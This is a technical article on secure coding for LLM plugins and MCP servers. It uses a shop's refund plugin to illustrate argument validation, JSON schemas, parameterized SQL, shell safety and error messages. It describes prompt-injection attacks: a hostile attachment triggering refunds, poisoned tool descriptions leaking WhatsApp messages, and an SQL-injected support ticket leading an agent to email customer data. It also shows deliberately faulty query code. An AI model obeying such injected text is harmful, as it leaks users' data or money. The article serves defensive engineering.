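# Secure coding for LLM plugins and the services they call

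## How a plugin call works and where secure-coding rules apply

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot, on its own, look up an order, open a file or move money. Developers give it those abilities through plugins, which are ordinary code outside the model that the model can cause to run. Vendors call them tools, skills or plugins, according to *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. The word plugin covers the ChatGPT-style plugins of 2023, function-calling tools, agent skills that contain code, and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each plugin offers one or more tools, each a single operation with a name, a description and defined parameters.

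The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools. An MCP server is a plugin that communicates through it. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The project published the current version on 28 July 2026, and its release post put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Secure coding means writing a program so that someone who controls part of its input cannot make it do things its developers never intended. Most of the rules come from web development and long predate LLMs, but they apply to plugins because plugins are programs. Plugins are unusual in that a language model writes their input.

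### One call, from request to reply

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant with an order-support plugin. The plugin has three tools: find_orders searches the shop's order database, fetch_attachment retrieves a file linked to an order, and issue_refund sends a refund request to a payment service. The database and the payment service are downstream services, systems the plugin contacts to do its work. A signed-in customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

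The host application, the program the customer types into, first assembles the text that the model will process. The shop controls the instructions, the customer controls the message, and the plugin's developer controls the descriptions of the three tools. The model receives all of this as a single block of text.

The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names find_orders and supplies arguments, perhaps the word "kettle" and a range of dates. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet, because the call is still only text. In MCP, the call is a short message in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The message has one field for the tool's name and another for its arguments.

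The host reads the call and decides what to do with it. In the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers, and enforces consent and security policy. The shop can stop a call at this point, before any plugin code runs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be in the loop, and it prescribes no particular way for people to interact with tools. The shop could reasonably let find_orders run unattended but ask the customer to confirm a refund.

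The plugin's code then turns the arguments into a database query, attaches its own credential (a password, key or token that proves its right to use the database) and sends the query. The developer controls this code, but the values in the query come from the model. The database receives a request from a known program with a valid credential, and nothing in an ordinary query shows that a language model chose the search terms.

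The database returns rows to the plugin, which passes them to the host. The host adds them to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The shop designed the columns, but other people filled many of them. Customers typed the delivery notes, and outside sellers wrote the product descriptions. The model may then answer the customer, or it may write calls to fetch_attachment and then issue_refund. If a seller uploaded the attachment, the model will generate the refund amount from a context that includes the seller's text.

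The July 2026 revision of MCP removes the session that earlier versions kept between client and server. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The MCP maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state. It also means that the identifier of a half-finished refund reaches the shop's plugin as text written by the model, so the plugin has to check that the refund belongs to the current customer.

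### Why model-written arguments count as untrusted

The arguments in a plugin call can be wrong even when the user is honest, like the customer with the cracked kettle. OWASP names two causes. The model may make a mistake, either because it performs poorly or because a harmless prompt was badly written. Or it may have read a prompt injection, which is text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. That text can come directly from the user, or indirectly from an email, a document, the result of an earlier call to a compromised plugin, or another AI agent in the same system.

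In the shop, a model error might swap two digits of an order number, so that issue_refund receives another customer's order number. An injected line in a seller's attachment might produce the same call. The plugin cannot distinguish the two, since both arrive as a well-formed request with a bad value, but it doesn't need to. Checking that the order belongs to this customer, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, stops both.

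NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* summarizes this as a Golden Rule: treat the LLM as a web browser under the user's complete control, and treat everything it generates as untrusted. Any service the model invokes should run in the context of that user. Web servers already have to recheck what a browser sends, because a user can alter any of it, including prices and record numbers that the page never displayed. NVIDIA also suggests that designers ask whether they would deliberately expose the same interface to the open internet. An issue_refund function that accepts any order number and any amount fails this test, while one that looks up the order's owner and price itself is much more likely to pass.

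The browser comparison treats the user as the possible attacker, but in an indirect injection the attacker is someone else and the user is the victim. Running each call with the customer's own authority keeps the attacker away from other customers' orders, but the attacker can still do anything this customer is entitled to do. In one attack scenario from OWASP's *LLM07*, its 2023-24 entry on insecure plugin design, an indirect injection causes a code-management plugin to transfer ownership of a user's repositories and lock the user out. An owner is normally allowed to transfer a repository, so running the call with the user's authority would not normally prevent this. Asking the owner to confirm the transfer would have helped, and OWASP recommends such confirmation for sensitive plugins.

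NVIDIA covers part of this gap with a separate rule that calls should avoid lasting changes unless the service requires them. In its appointment example, the plugin returns a link to a pre-filled form, which the user reviews and submits. The shop could handle refunds the same way.

All these checks belong in code outside the model. The shop can instruct the model never to refund more than the purchase price, and this will probably help in normal use, but injected text in the same context can counteract the instruction. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a contributor to OWASP's earlier list, wanted the advice on system prompts to start with the rule that every security control has to sit outside the LLM. NVIDIA proposes putting a small internal interface in front of each external resource. That interface holds the validation code and the credentials, so the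 model never has access to either.

### Which rule applies at which step

Secure-coding guidelines turn such advice into requirements that a developer can follow and a tester can verify. One widely used set is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), whose version 5.0.0 OWASP released on 30 May 2025. Under requirement 1.2.5, for example, the tester verifies that an application protects against operating-system command injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into one that the program runs. The standard has 17 chapters, which arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* sorts by the quality they protect, such as access control or confidentiality. OWASP wrote ASVS for web applications, but a plugin that takes requests and queries a database has most of the same weak points. OWASP has also modelled a separate catalogue for AI systems, AISVS, on ASVS.

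While ASVS lists what sound code does, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers each type of flaw so that developers, testing tools and vulnerability reports can refer to it in the same way. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) links the execution of attacker-supplied code on MCP systems to CWE-77, 78, 94 and 95. All four are forms of command or code injection that predate MCP.

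Under the November 2025 version of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), servers must validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, validate results before the model receives them, set time limits and keep a log. The server duties, which fall to the plugin's developer, are mandatory, but the protocol does not enforce them. The MCP documentation acknowledges this in a passage that the NSA quotes, and a server that meets none of these requirements can still connect and answer calls.

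The table shows where the main rules apply along the path of a call. In a parameterized call, the program passes fixed code and variable data separately. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account.

| Step | Who controls the data | Rule | Where developers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads the tool call | The model, and anyone whose text is in its context | Offer only the tools the task needs; have the user confirm sensitive actions; log the call | Model Context Protocol; OWASP on excessive agency |
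| Plugin receives the arguments | The same | Check each argument's type, range and size | Model Context Protocol; NSA |
| Plugin builds a query or command | The developer writes the code; the model supplies the values | Use parameterized calls | ASVS chapter 1 (encoding and sanitization); CWE-77, 78, 94, 95 |
| Plugin contacts the downstream service | The plugin's operator holds the credential | Keep credentials away from the model; act with the user's authority | ASVS chapters 6 (authentication), 10 (OAuth) and 14 (data protection); NVIDIA |
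| Downstream service handles the request | The service's owner controls the checks; the values still come from the model | Check that this user may act on this record | ASVS chapter 8 (authorization); OWASP on excessive agency |
| Result returns to the model | Whoever wrote the stored content | Treat it as untrusted and filter it | Model Context Protocol; NSA |

A gateway in front of the plugin can do some of these checks, but not all of them. Since July 2026, MCP messages sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can permit or refuse a call without reading the message body. The shop could use this to bar trainee staff from calling issue_refund. But the order number is in the arguments, which the gateway has not read, so the plugin and the payment service still have to check whose order it is.

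### How the guidance for plugins developed

OWASP first gave plugins an entry of their own in the 2023-24 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications. At that time, OWASP observed, plugins were likely to accept free text from the model with no validation or type checking, partly to cope with limits on context size. It listed five common faults, and each is easy to picture in the order-support plugin:

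- The plugin takes all its parameters in a single text field. find_orders would accept a sentence, and its code would have to work out which part was the date.
- It accepts configuration strings that can override whole settings. A caller could then point find_orders at a different database.
- It accepts raw programming statements, or statements in the database language SQL, where it should accept parameters.
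- It establishes who the caller is without checking that the caller may use this particular plugin. Any member of staff who can log in could issue refunds.
- It treats everything the model writes as the user's own words, and acts on it without further authorization.

Accepting free text, configuration strings or raw SQL is a fault of interface design because it gives the caller far more power than the task requires. The remaining two faults are failures of authorization, which input checking cannot fix. OWASP limited the entry to plugins that a developer writes and covered third-party plugins under supply-chain risks.

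The 2025 edition dropped the entry, according to Secure Code Warrior's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Its label, LLM07, now refers to system prompt leakage, so older references can confuse readers. Much of the advice moved to the entry on excessive agency, where OWASP traces damage to plugins with too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act unsupervised. The advice to follow ASVS remained, but the emphasis shifted from how a plugin reads its input towards how much it can do. rharang suggested renaming the entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs.

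The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, has no plugin entry either, going by the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Incident data influenced the order for the first time: according to the security vendor Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a vote of practitioners made up 75 percent of the weighting and a set of 6,639 real incidents made up the rest.

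Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's 2026 list, though it would have missed the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if victims did not report them. Plugin developers don't need to settle the question, because the design advice does not depend on the ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the OWASP (2026) announcement that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and must put enforceable controls around what these systems can access and do. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that OWASP now directs readers to a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for systems whose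 models can call tools.

Top 10 lists rank risks and leave little room for instructions on building a server. OWASP published such instructions in February 2026 in *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026). OWASP argues that MCP servers differ from traditional programming interfaces because they work with permissions that users have delegated, their sets of tools can change, and one call leads to another, so a single flaw can do more harm. The guide's eight parts range from architecture to continuous testing. In its *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, the compliance firm Bastion groups the OWASP guide's minimum requirements into five items: strong identity and central policy, isolation between sessions, controlled tools, validation of every message against a schema (a formal description of the permitted fields and types), and hardened deployment with logging. Nearly all of these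 would be familiar to a web developer. Controlling tools is newer, because a tool's description can contain hidden instructions for the model and a tool can change after someone has approved it. OWASP's recommendations include cryptographic signatures on tool descriptions. Bastion points out that MCP had no built-in way to sign them, so the part a team can adopt straight away is a formal approval process.

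The NSA's information sheet followed in May 2026. In the NSA's view, authentication, authorization and input validation remain necessary wherever an organization uses MCP, but they are insufficient because agent systems bring risks that established defences do not adequately address: agents can call new tools while running, one component assumes that another's output is valid, and information leaks or blends between tasks that share a context. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had made a similar distinction in March. Its *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separated traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new forms of attack. A few details of the NSA's guidance soon became outdated. For example, it criticized the handling of sessions two months before MCP abolished them at the protocol level.

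The NSA's cases support both points. In one, open-source MCP agents ran arbitrary commands because they did not sanitize tool parameters before executing them. Applying the second and third rows of the table would have caught this flaw. In another, researchers connected a malicious MCP server to the same client as a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the client into exposing the user's messages through the trusted server. The attack required no coding error in the trusted server, only that text from both servers reached the same model.

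Even so, most of what the NSA recommends is established practice applied at more points: validate parameters, confine each tool to a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), grant least privilege, filter outputs, log calls and install patches. The order-support plugin shows the limits of these practices. Suppose an attachment contains hostile text, and the model responds by calling issue_refund for a real order at the price the customer paid. The customer didn't ask for the refund, but only the customer knows that. The arguments are valid and the customer is entitled to the refund, so the payment service has no basis for rejecting the call.

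## Checking arguments on the way in and results on the way out

A plugin has to check a call before it uses any value in it. This stops malformed requests and impossible amounts, whether they come from an attacker or a model's mistake. It will not catch a refund that is valid but unwanted, like the one a hostile attachment might prompt.

### The order of the checks

The plugin parses the message first, enforcing a maximum size, decoding the text into one character set and turning the JSON into named values. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist for developers, puts decoding before validation. Otherwise a value could pass a check in one encoding and mean something else in another. MITRE, which maintains the CWE list of weaknesses, suggests making parsing a distinct layer between raw input and the program's own data, because scattered parsing code makes errors and inconsistencies more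 likely. In the order-support plugin, only one function would read the raw message.

Next, the plugin rejects any field that the tool does not define. Some web frameworks automatically copy every submitted field into an internal record. OWASP's *C5* (2018) gives the example of a user record with a privilege-level field, which a malicious user can change by adding that field to an ordinary form submission. If issue_refund copied its arguments this way, an extra field named "approved" might let a refund skip review. The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)* lets developers either reject or drop unexpected input. Rejecting is safer for a plugin, because if it silently drops a currency field, the model may tell the customer that euros are on the way when the shop has sent dollars.

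The plugin then checks each value's type, length, range and format. The refund amount has to be a number above zero, since a payment system might treat a negative refund as a charge. The NSA also recommends checking for missing fields and excessive sizes, because either can make a tool unstable or help an attacker with prompt injection or denial of service. Rules should describe what the plugin accepts, because nobody can list every bad value in advance.

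The final checks look at values in combination. The start and end dates of a range can each be valid even if the end comes before the start. *Input Validation*, which reproduces requirements from version 4.0.3 of ASVS, includes a check that related fields are reasonable together. The NSA also recommends considering where a value will end up. In its example, a mathematics tool takes a "context" parameter alongside the problem to solve. The problem and the answer look ordinary, but an attacker can manipulate the context so that the tool reads or writes files. For similar reasons, the NSA advises blocking or restricting parameters that one component would forward to another when their source is unclear or may be a user. An order-support plugin that passed an "options" field straight to the payment service would expose features that the shop's developers may never have looked at.

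These checks have to run on a system that the attacker does not control. In practice, the plugin's own code has to do them, regardless of what the host has already checked.

### Separate fields, configuration strings and free text

Checks like these depend on identifying what each value represents. With separate typed fields, the plugin can compare the amount with a limit directly. If issue_refund accepted a sentence instead, anyone who could influence the sentence could also influence which part the code read as the amount.

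A configuration string is worse, because it changes how the plugin works. In one OWASP scenario, a plugin that searches a vector store (a database that finds texts with similar meanings) accepts the whole connection string as an argument. An attacker who changes the host or database name can explore other stores and copy their contents. Another plugin accepts the base address of a weather service, so an attacker can point it at their own site and feed text to the model. Removing the parameter solves both problems. NVIDIA recommends hard-coding addresses and paths wherever possible, and inserting the few remaining values into audited templates.

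Some tools have to accept free text, for example if the shop's staff want to search with phrases like "kettles sent to Leeds in early March". For these, OWASP recommends a second layer of typed calls that parses and validates the request. Here, find_orders would accept the phrase, and a parser would turn it into a call to search_orders with a product, a city, a start date and an end date. The search_orders function checks all four values and is the only code that can reach the database. A misleading phrase can still produce the wrong search, but only a kind of search that search_orders offers. This holds even if a second language model does the parsing, as long as search_orders treats that model's output as untrusted too.

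Text that no program needs to interpret, such as a customer's reason for returning a kettle, can remain a plain string with a maximum length.

### A schema for refunds

Developers usually write rules about form as a schema. MCP uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing JSON data, and every MCP tool publishes an input schema. One for issue_refund(order_id, amount) could look like this:

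```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 8,
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": "number",
      "description": "Refund in US dollars",
      "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
      "maximum": 500
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema requires an order number of exactly eight digits and an amount above zero and no more than 500. Its last line disallows any other fields. A validator that applies this schema rejects a refund of $800.

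But suppose the cracked kettle cost $40. The $400 refund still passes, because a schema checks the form of a request and has no access to the order's price. A lower maximum wouldn't solve this, since a $30 limit would block the correct $40 refund for the kettle and still allow a $30 refund on a $10 mug. The schema also can't check whose order it is or whether the shop has already refunded it. Code that can read the shop's records has to check all three, and the payment service needs its own check.

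Developers can use JSON Schema's built-in formats, such as "email" or "uuid", instead of writing a pattern. However, the 2020-12 version of the standard treats the format keyword as an annotation by default, so a validator may accept a malformed value unless the developer turns on format checking.

### What tool schemas can express since July 2026

Until this year, the top level of an MCP input schema could contain only a type, a set of properties and a list of required properties, according to *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), the proposal that changed the rule. The July 2026 version of MCP allows the full vocabulary of JSON Schema 2020-12. This lets developers turn many rules they used to write as prose into rules that a program can check, although Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists it as a minor change.

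A schema can now define alternatives, so that find_orders accepts either an order number or a customer name but not both. It can set conditions, such as requiring a reason code for any refund above $200. It can also define a fragment once, for example the format of an order number, and reuse it in several places. The input schema as a whole must still describe an object, because a tool's arguments are always named fields.

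*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates a bank transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for any amount above $10,000. The schema also fixes the code's value, so anyone who can read the schema can read the code. That is acceptable in a demonstration, but Caldeira notes that a production system would verify the approval on the server. The schema also uses unevaluatedProperties instead of the older additionalProperties, which accounts only for properties listed beside it and so can wrongly reject fields that come from a referenced fragment or from one of several alternatives.

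The larger vocabulary brought two new risks, both of which let a tool's author attack whoever processes its schema. First, a reference in a schema can point to a web address. If a host fetched every such address automatically, a malicious tool definition could direct the host's requests, including to addresses inside a private network (server-side request forgery, or SSRF). The address could also return a huge file to exhaust the host's resources. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids implementations from fetching network references automatically. They may offer fetching as an option, but it must be off by default. It should also permit only listed hosts, or at least refuse local and private addresses, and limit time and size. If a schema cannot be validated because a reference is missing, the implementation should reject it. Accepting any value for the missing part would let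 an attacker disable a check by breaking a link.

The second risk is computing time, because a schema can nest alternatives and conditions inside one another, and some combinations are very slow to validate. Implementations should limit the schema's depth, the number of its parts or the time each validation can take. These limits are recommended, but the ban on automatic fetching is binding.

Publishing a schema does not enforce it. In research-hub's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Ola Hungerford reports that neither the TypeScript nor the Python development kit for MCP validates 2020-12 inputs faithfully by default, so a server's developer has to add a suitable validator. Hungerford also tested 24 models on six schemas, each demonstrating a different feature, with 20 trials per pairing. Most models followed most schemas every time, but two Qwen models produced invalid arguments for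 a top-level choice between alternatives on every host that accepted the schema. Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older chat interface refused that schema before the model could try it. The prompts were also favorable to the models. Gemma 4 31B handled the same feature in 65 percent of trials with a helpful prompt and in none with a more natural one.

A developer whose plugin must work with many models has a reason to keep schemas simple. For example, one tool that searches by order number and another that searches by name can replace a single tool that accepts either.

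### Checking results before the model reads them

Results can contain data the user should not see or text that steers the model. They can also be too large, which is the easiest problem to control. A search for "kettle" might match thousands of orders, so find_orders should cap the number of rows and the length of each text field. It should also mark any results it has cut, or the model may treat a partial list as complete.

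The plugin can then check the result's structure. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool to publish an output schema. If it does, the server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client should verify that they do. Since July, a structured result can be any JSON value, so find_orders can return a plain list of orders. Some older clients accept only objects, so McBride and Hungerford's proposal requires a server that returns a list to send the same data as text too. The output schema doesn't cover this text, which the host may give to the model, so the plugin should generate it from data that has already passed the schema check.

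NVIDIA recommends checking every output for private information before it returns to the model. It warns about services that echo details of the request, such as the user's identity or network address, and calls these a "persistent headache". Leaked keys need particular care. For ordinary personal data, the simplest approach is to build each result from a list of permitted fields. For example, find_orders would copy only the order number, date, item and price from each row. If someone later added a column of phone numbers to the database, find_orders would not pass it to the model.

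Text that passes these checks is still untrusted, because a seller's product description, for example, can pass them all and still contain instructions to the model. The NSA recommends scanning even a vetted component's output for disallowed keywords and signs of injected prompts, and logging each tool's output before passing it to another tool. Keyword scanning will catch crude attempts, but an attacker can rephrase. Leaving text out is more dependable where the task permits it. To judge a refund, the model needs the price and delivery date, but usually not the seller's description.

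### Unchecked data in real plugins

In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for missing checks on arguments and results in open-source MCP servers. They traced arguments from the caller to sinks, which are operations that are dangerous when an attacker controls their input, such as running a command or querying a database. They also traced outside content, such as web pages and log files, to the results that tools return. They assumed that the host, client and server were all honest, and that the attacker could only supply input or control content that a server reads.

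The program MCP-BiFlow analyzes source code without running it. It first finds the function that handles each tool, which is hard because servers register tools in many ways. It then marks where untrusted data enters and follows it through assignments and function calls, forwards from the arguments and backwards from the results. It drops a path if it finds an effective safeguard there, such as a strict allowlist or a parameterized query. A language model helps only with ambiguous cases, for example when it is unclear whether a check removes the attacker's influence.

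The researchers tested the program on 32 known vulnerabilities, and it found 30. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which two it missed.) MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP, found 11. Among general-purpose analyzers, Snyk Code found 10, Semgrep found 8 and CodeQL found 1. All 32 cases were real flaws, so the test does not measure false alarms.

Hou and colleagues then ran the program on 15,452 repositories. It produced 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of those paths, 111 led to code execution, 5 to database queries and 2 to SSRF. The 87 servers are about 0.6 percent of the repositories, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many servers are unsafe, because the reviewers applied strict standards and the program does not check for flaws in authorization or business logic, such as one that allows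 a $400 refund on a $40 kettle.

Fixed targets and input checks had already protected many servers that looked vulnerable. In the first round of review, the researchers dismissed 216 candidate groups. In 122 of these, the user's input did not control where the request went, and in 53 the target was fixed or set by configuration. In another 21, local validation had made it impossible to exploit a shell command.

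Two of the confirmed flaws show how a check can fall short. A text-editing server required file paths to be absolute and then inserted them into a shell command, but an absolute path can still contain characters with a special meaning to the shell. A second server fetched public vulnerability reports and passed the response to a function that runs text as program code. There the danger came from the service's reply, which an ordinary JSON parser would have read without running.

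There is less evidence for the return direction. All 118 confirmed paths end in a dangerous operation on the server, and none consists only of hostile text reaching the model. Among the 32 known cases, eight involve both directions and none involves the return direction alone. The researchers attribute this to how vulnerabilities are reported, since public advisories usually describe a concrete harmful operation. It is also hard to say when the return flow counts as a flaw, because a tool that returns a web page is doing what its developer intended.

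### Error messages that help the model and not the attacker

Advice conflicts on what a plugin should return when a check fails. NVIDIA wants developers to intercept and rewrite errors from external services so that they don't reveal which service the plugin called or why it failed. If the user lacked permission, the reply should read as though the attempt had never happened. OWASP's scenarios illustrate the risk of revealing more, with an attacker who sends a plugin unexpected input, learns from its error messages how it works, and then exploits a known flaw in third-party software.

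However, a model needs an error message that explains what went wrong before it can fix a failed call. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. Protocol errors cover problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, which a model is less likely to fix. Tool execution errors cover failed validation, violations of business rules and failures of an outside service, and clients should pass them to the model so that it can try again. One example error in the specification includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future.

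Caldeira's bank demonstration shows how a specific error message can help an agent correct a rejected call. He sent the same $12,500 transfer, without its approval code, to two versions of the tool. Neither recorded the transfer while the code was missing, but they returned different errors. One returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped because the message didn't distinguish a missing field from a lack of funds. The other named the missing field, so the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, tried once more and completed the transfer. Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call because capable models often include it unprompted, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the more specific error helps.

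He draws the line between the two kinds of failure that the agent met. If a call breaks the schema, the error should name the field and the rule. If the service refuses a well-formed request, for lack of funds or as a matter of policy, the error can stay vague. This largely settles the conflict with NVIDIA's advice, because the model already has the schema, and repeating one of its rules reveals nothing new. For the $800 refund, the order-support plugin could return this:

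```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "amount must be above 0 and at most 500 US dollars. This call made no refund. Staff handle larger refunds."
    }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The message shows the model which value to correct and what happened to the money. It leaves out the payment service, its software and its address. The plugin writes those details to an internal log, where the shop's developers can find them.

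Error messages about orders need to reveal less. If the plugin answered "no such order" for some numbers and "this order belongs to someone else" for others, an attacker could learn which order numbers exist. Giving the same reply in both cases, perhaps "This order is not available for a refund", prevents this. An honest customer who mistyped a number gets less help, though the model can still ask them to check it. The shop can also hide whole tools from users who should not know about them, because MCP lets the list of tools vary with the caller's authorization. A trainee's assistant would never see issue_refund, so the plugin would not need to disguise a refusal to run it.

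An agent can also use a helpful error message to retry a call. Caldeira recommends capping retries and recording failed arguments so that the agent cannot send the same invalid call again. Neither measure stops a model that reads the $500 limit from splitting an $800 refund into two of $400. Each call would pass the schema, so the plugin also has to add up what the shop has already refunded on the order.

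## Keeping arguments from being run as commands, queries or code

A value can pass every check on its form and still do damage if the plugin joins it to program code. Many legitimate values contain characters that have a meaning in code. The name O'Brien, for example, contains an apostrophe, which marks the end of a piece of text in SQL. If a plugin builds a query by joining fixed SQL and a customer's name into one string, the database cannot distinguish the developer's characters from the customer's. A search for O'Brien will probably fail with a syntax error, but someone who chooses what follows the apostrophe can add instructions to the query.

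Shell commands and program code are open to injection for the same reason. An interpreter, a program that reads text as instructions, receives code and data in a single string and treats all of it as code. Stripping out dangerous characters is a poor fix, because they differ between interpreters and some appear in legitimate data, such as the apostrophe in O'Brien. Parameterized calls avoid the problem because the data never becomes part of the code.

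### The find_orders query

Suppose the developer of find_orders wants customers to be able to search in any way they like, and lets the model write the search condition. In Python, with a PostgreSQL database, the faulty version could look like this:

```python
def find_orders(where):
    sql = "SELECT order_id, placed_on, item, price FROM orders WHERE " + where
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
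```

Letting the model write the SQL condition for an order lookup will work well in a demonstration, because models are good at this, but it also lets the caller write a condition that is true of every order in the shop. Putting a fixed condition on the customer's number before the model's text doesn't prevent this, because an "or" in that text can bypass it. With some database drivers, the text can also end the query and start a new one.

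The repaired version accepts separate values:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "placed_on", "price": "price"}
DIRECTIONS = {"ascending": "ASC", "descending": "DESC"}

def find_orders(customer_id, item, start, end,
                sort="date", direction="descending"):
    column = SORT_COLUMNS[sort]
    order = DIRECTIONS[direction]
    sql = f"""
        SELECT order_id, placed_on, item, price
        FROM orders
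        WHERE customer_id = %s
          AND strpos(lower(item), lower(%s)) > 0
          AND placed_on BETWEEN %s AND %s
        ORDER BY {column} {order}
        LIMIT 50
    """
    return db.execute(sql, (customer_id, item, start, end)).fetchall()
```

Each %s is a placeholder. The code passes the four values as a second argument to db.execute, and the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain. The plugin takes customer_id from the signed-in session, so the model cannot set it.

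Placeholders work only for values. A column name is part of the query's code, so it can't be passed as a bound value, and developers often go back to joining strings when they add sorting. Instead, the model can send the word "date" or "price", and the plugin can look up the matching column in a list the developer wrote. Any other word causes an error before the query runs.

A bound value can also contain characters that have a special meaning to the function or operator that receives it. If the query used SQL's LIKE operator to search for items, a percent sign in the value would match any text. The strpos function looks for the exact characters in the value.

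The plugin should also connect through an account that can do nothing except this search:

```sql
CREATE ROLE order_search LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, placed_on, item, price)
    ON orders TO order_search;
```

If another developer later adds a faulty query to the plugin, an attacker who exploits it cannot change or delete orders or read the delivery addresses. They could still read these five columns for every customer, so the plugin still needs bound parameters even though the account limits the damage.

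### Database plugins that accept whole queries

Many database plugins let the model write the entire query, because their developers cannot predict what users will ask. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL did this, and ran each query inside a read-only transaction that was meant to be a safeguard. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the safeguard failed because the database driver accepted several statements in one string, so a caller could end the transaction and then run anything the account allowed.

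Datadog recommends a restricted database account in any case, but found that this alone is not enough. The server reused its database connections, so a caller who escaped the transaction could change a connection's settings for whoever used it next. For example, setting the time limit to one millisecond would make almost every later query on that connection fail. Datadog's patch therefore uses a prepared statement, which can hold only one statement, and closes the connection after every call. Even with the patch, the caller can still read any table the account can read.

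A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but never published the fix as a package. In August 2025, developers were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database that runs inside another program, put the caller's text straight into SQL statements. In Trend Micro's scenario, an attacker uses SQL injection to deliver a prompt injection. The attacker submits a support ticket whose text adds a second ticket to the database, with the status "open" so that it skips the screening that pending tickets receive. The AI agent that handles open tickets follows the instructions in the second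 ticket and emails customer data to the attacker.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the project two weeks earlier and replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope. It planned no patch, although developers had already copied the code more than 5,000 times. The code had always carried a notice that it was not for production use.

Trend Micro advises those developers to use placeholders and to permit only listed table names, but its sample patch is weaker than this advice. The patch accepts a list of parameters, but it still takes the query text from the caller and rejects any text that contains a semicolon. This blocks a second statement, but it also blocks legitimate searches for text that includes a semicolon. A caller can still write any single statement, and the parameters don't prevent this because they protect a query only if the developer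 wrote its text.

In May 2026, researchers at the internet company Akamai disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database. PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* attributes the flaw to the exec_query tool in versions before 0.6.1. Akamai also found an SQL injection flaw in a server from the database company StarTree. StarTree responded by adding a login option, which limits who can exploit the flaw but does not remove it.

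Datadog's researchers say that they would never have let users run arbitrary SQL in a traditional application, but that agents often need open-ended tools. The order-support plugin doesn't need arbitrary SQL, because customers ask about their orders in only a few ways. A tool for the shop's analysts might, and the permissions of its database account would then determine what data it can expose.

### Shell commands

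A shell reads a line of text, splits it into a program name and arguments, and gives special meaning to characters such as semicolons and quotation marks. A plugin that inserts an argument into that line lets whoever wrote the argument add commands.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (*VIPER-MCP*, 2026) found a command injection flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container. One of its 16 MCP tools, which writes files, inserted the destination path unchecked into shell commands that ran with administrator rights. A path with the right punctuation could end the intended command and start another with full control of the container.

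The file-writing tool doesn't need a shell, because programming languages have functions that write files directly and never treat the path as a command. The plugin still has to check where the path leads. If a plugin must start another program, it can pass the program's name and arguments as a list, using subprocess.run in Python or execFile in JavaScript, with the shell option off. The operating system then passes each argument to the program unchanged, so a semicolon in an argument can't start a new command. This protection is weaker on Windows, where starting a batch file runs the command shell even if the developer didn't ask for one.

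Developers can't rely on the model's caution in place of this repair. Sun and colleagues observe that an agent may rewrite an openly malicious argument before calling the tool. But their testing program, which confirms flaws by prompting a real agent, revises its prompts until one works.

### Values that a program reads as options

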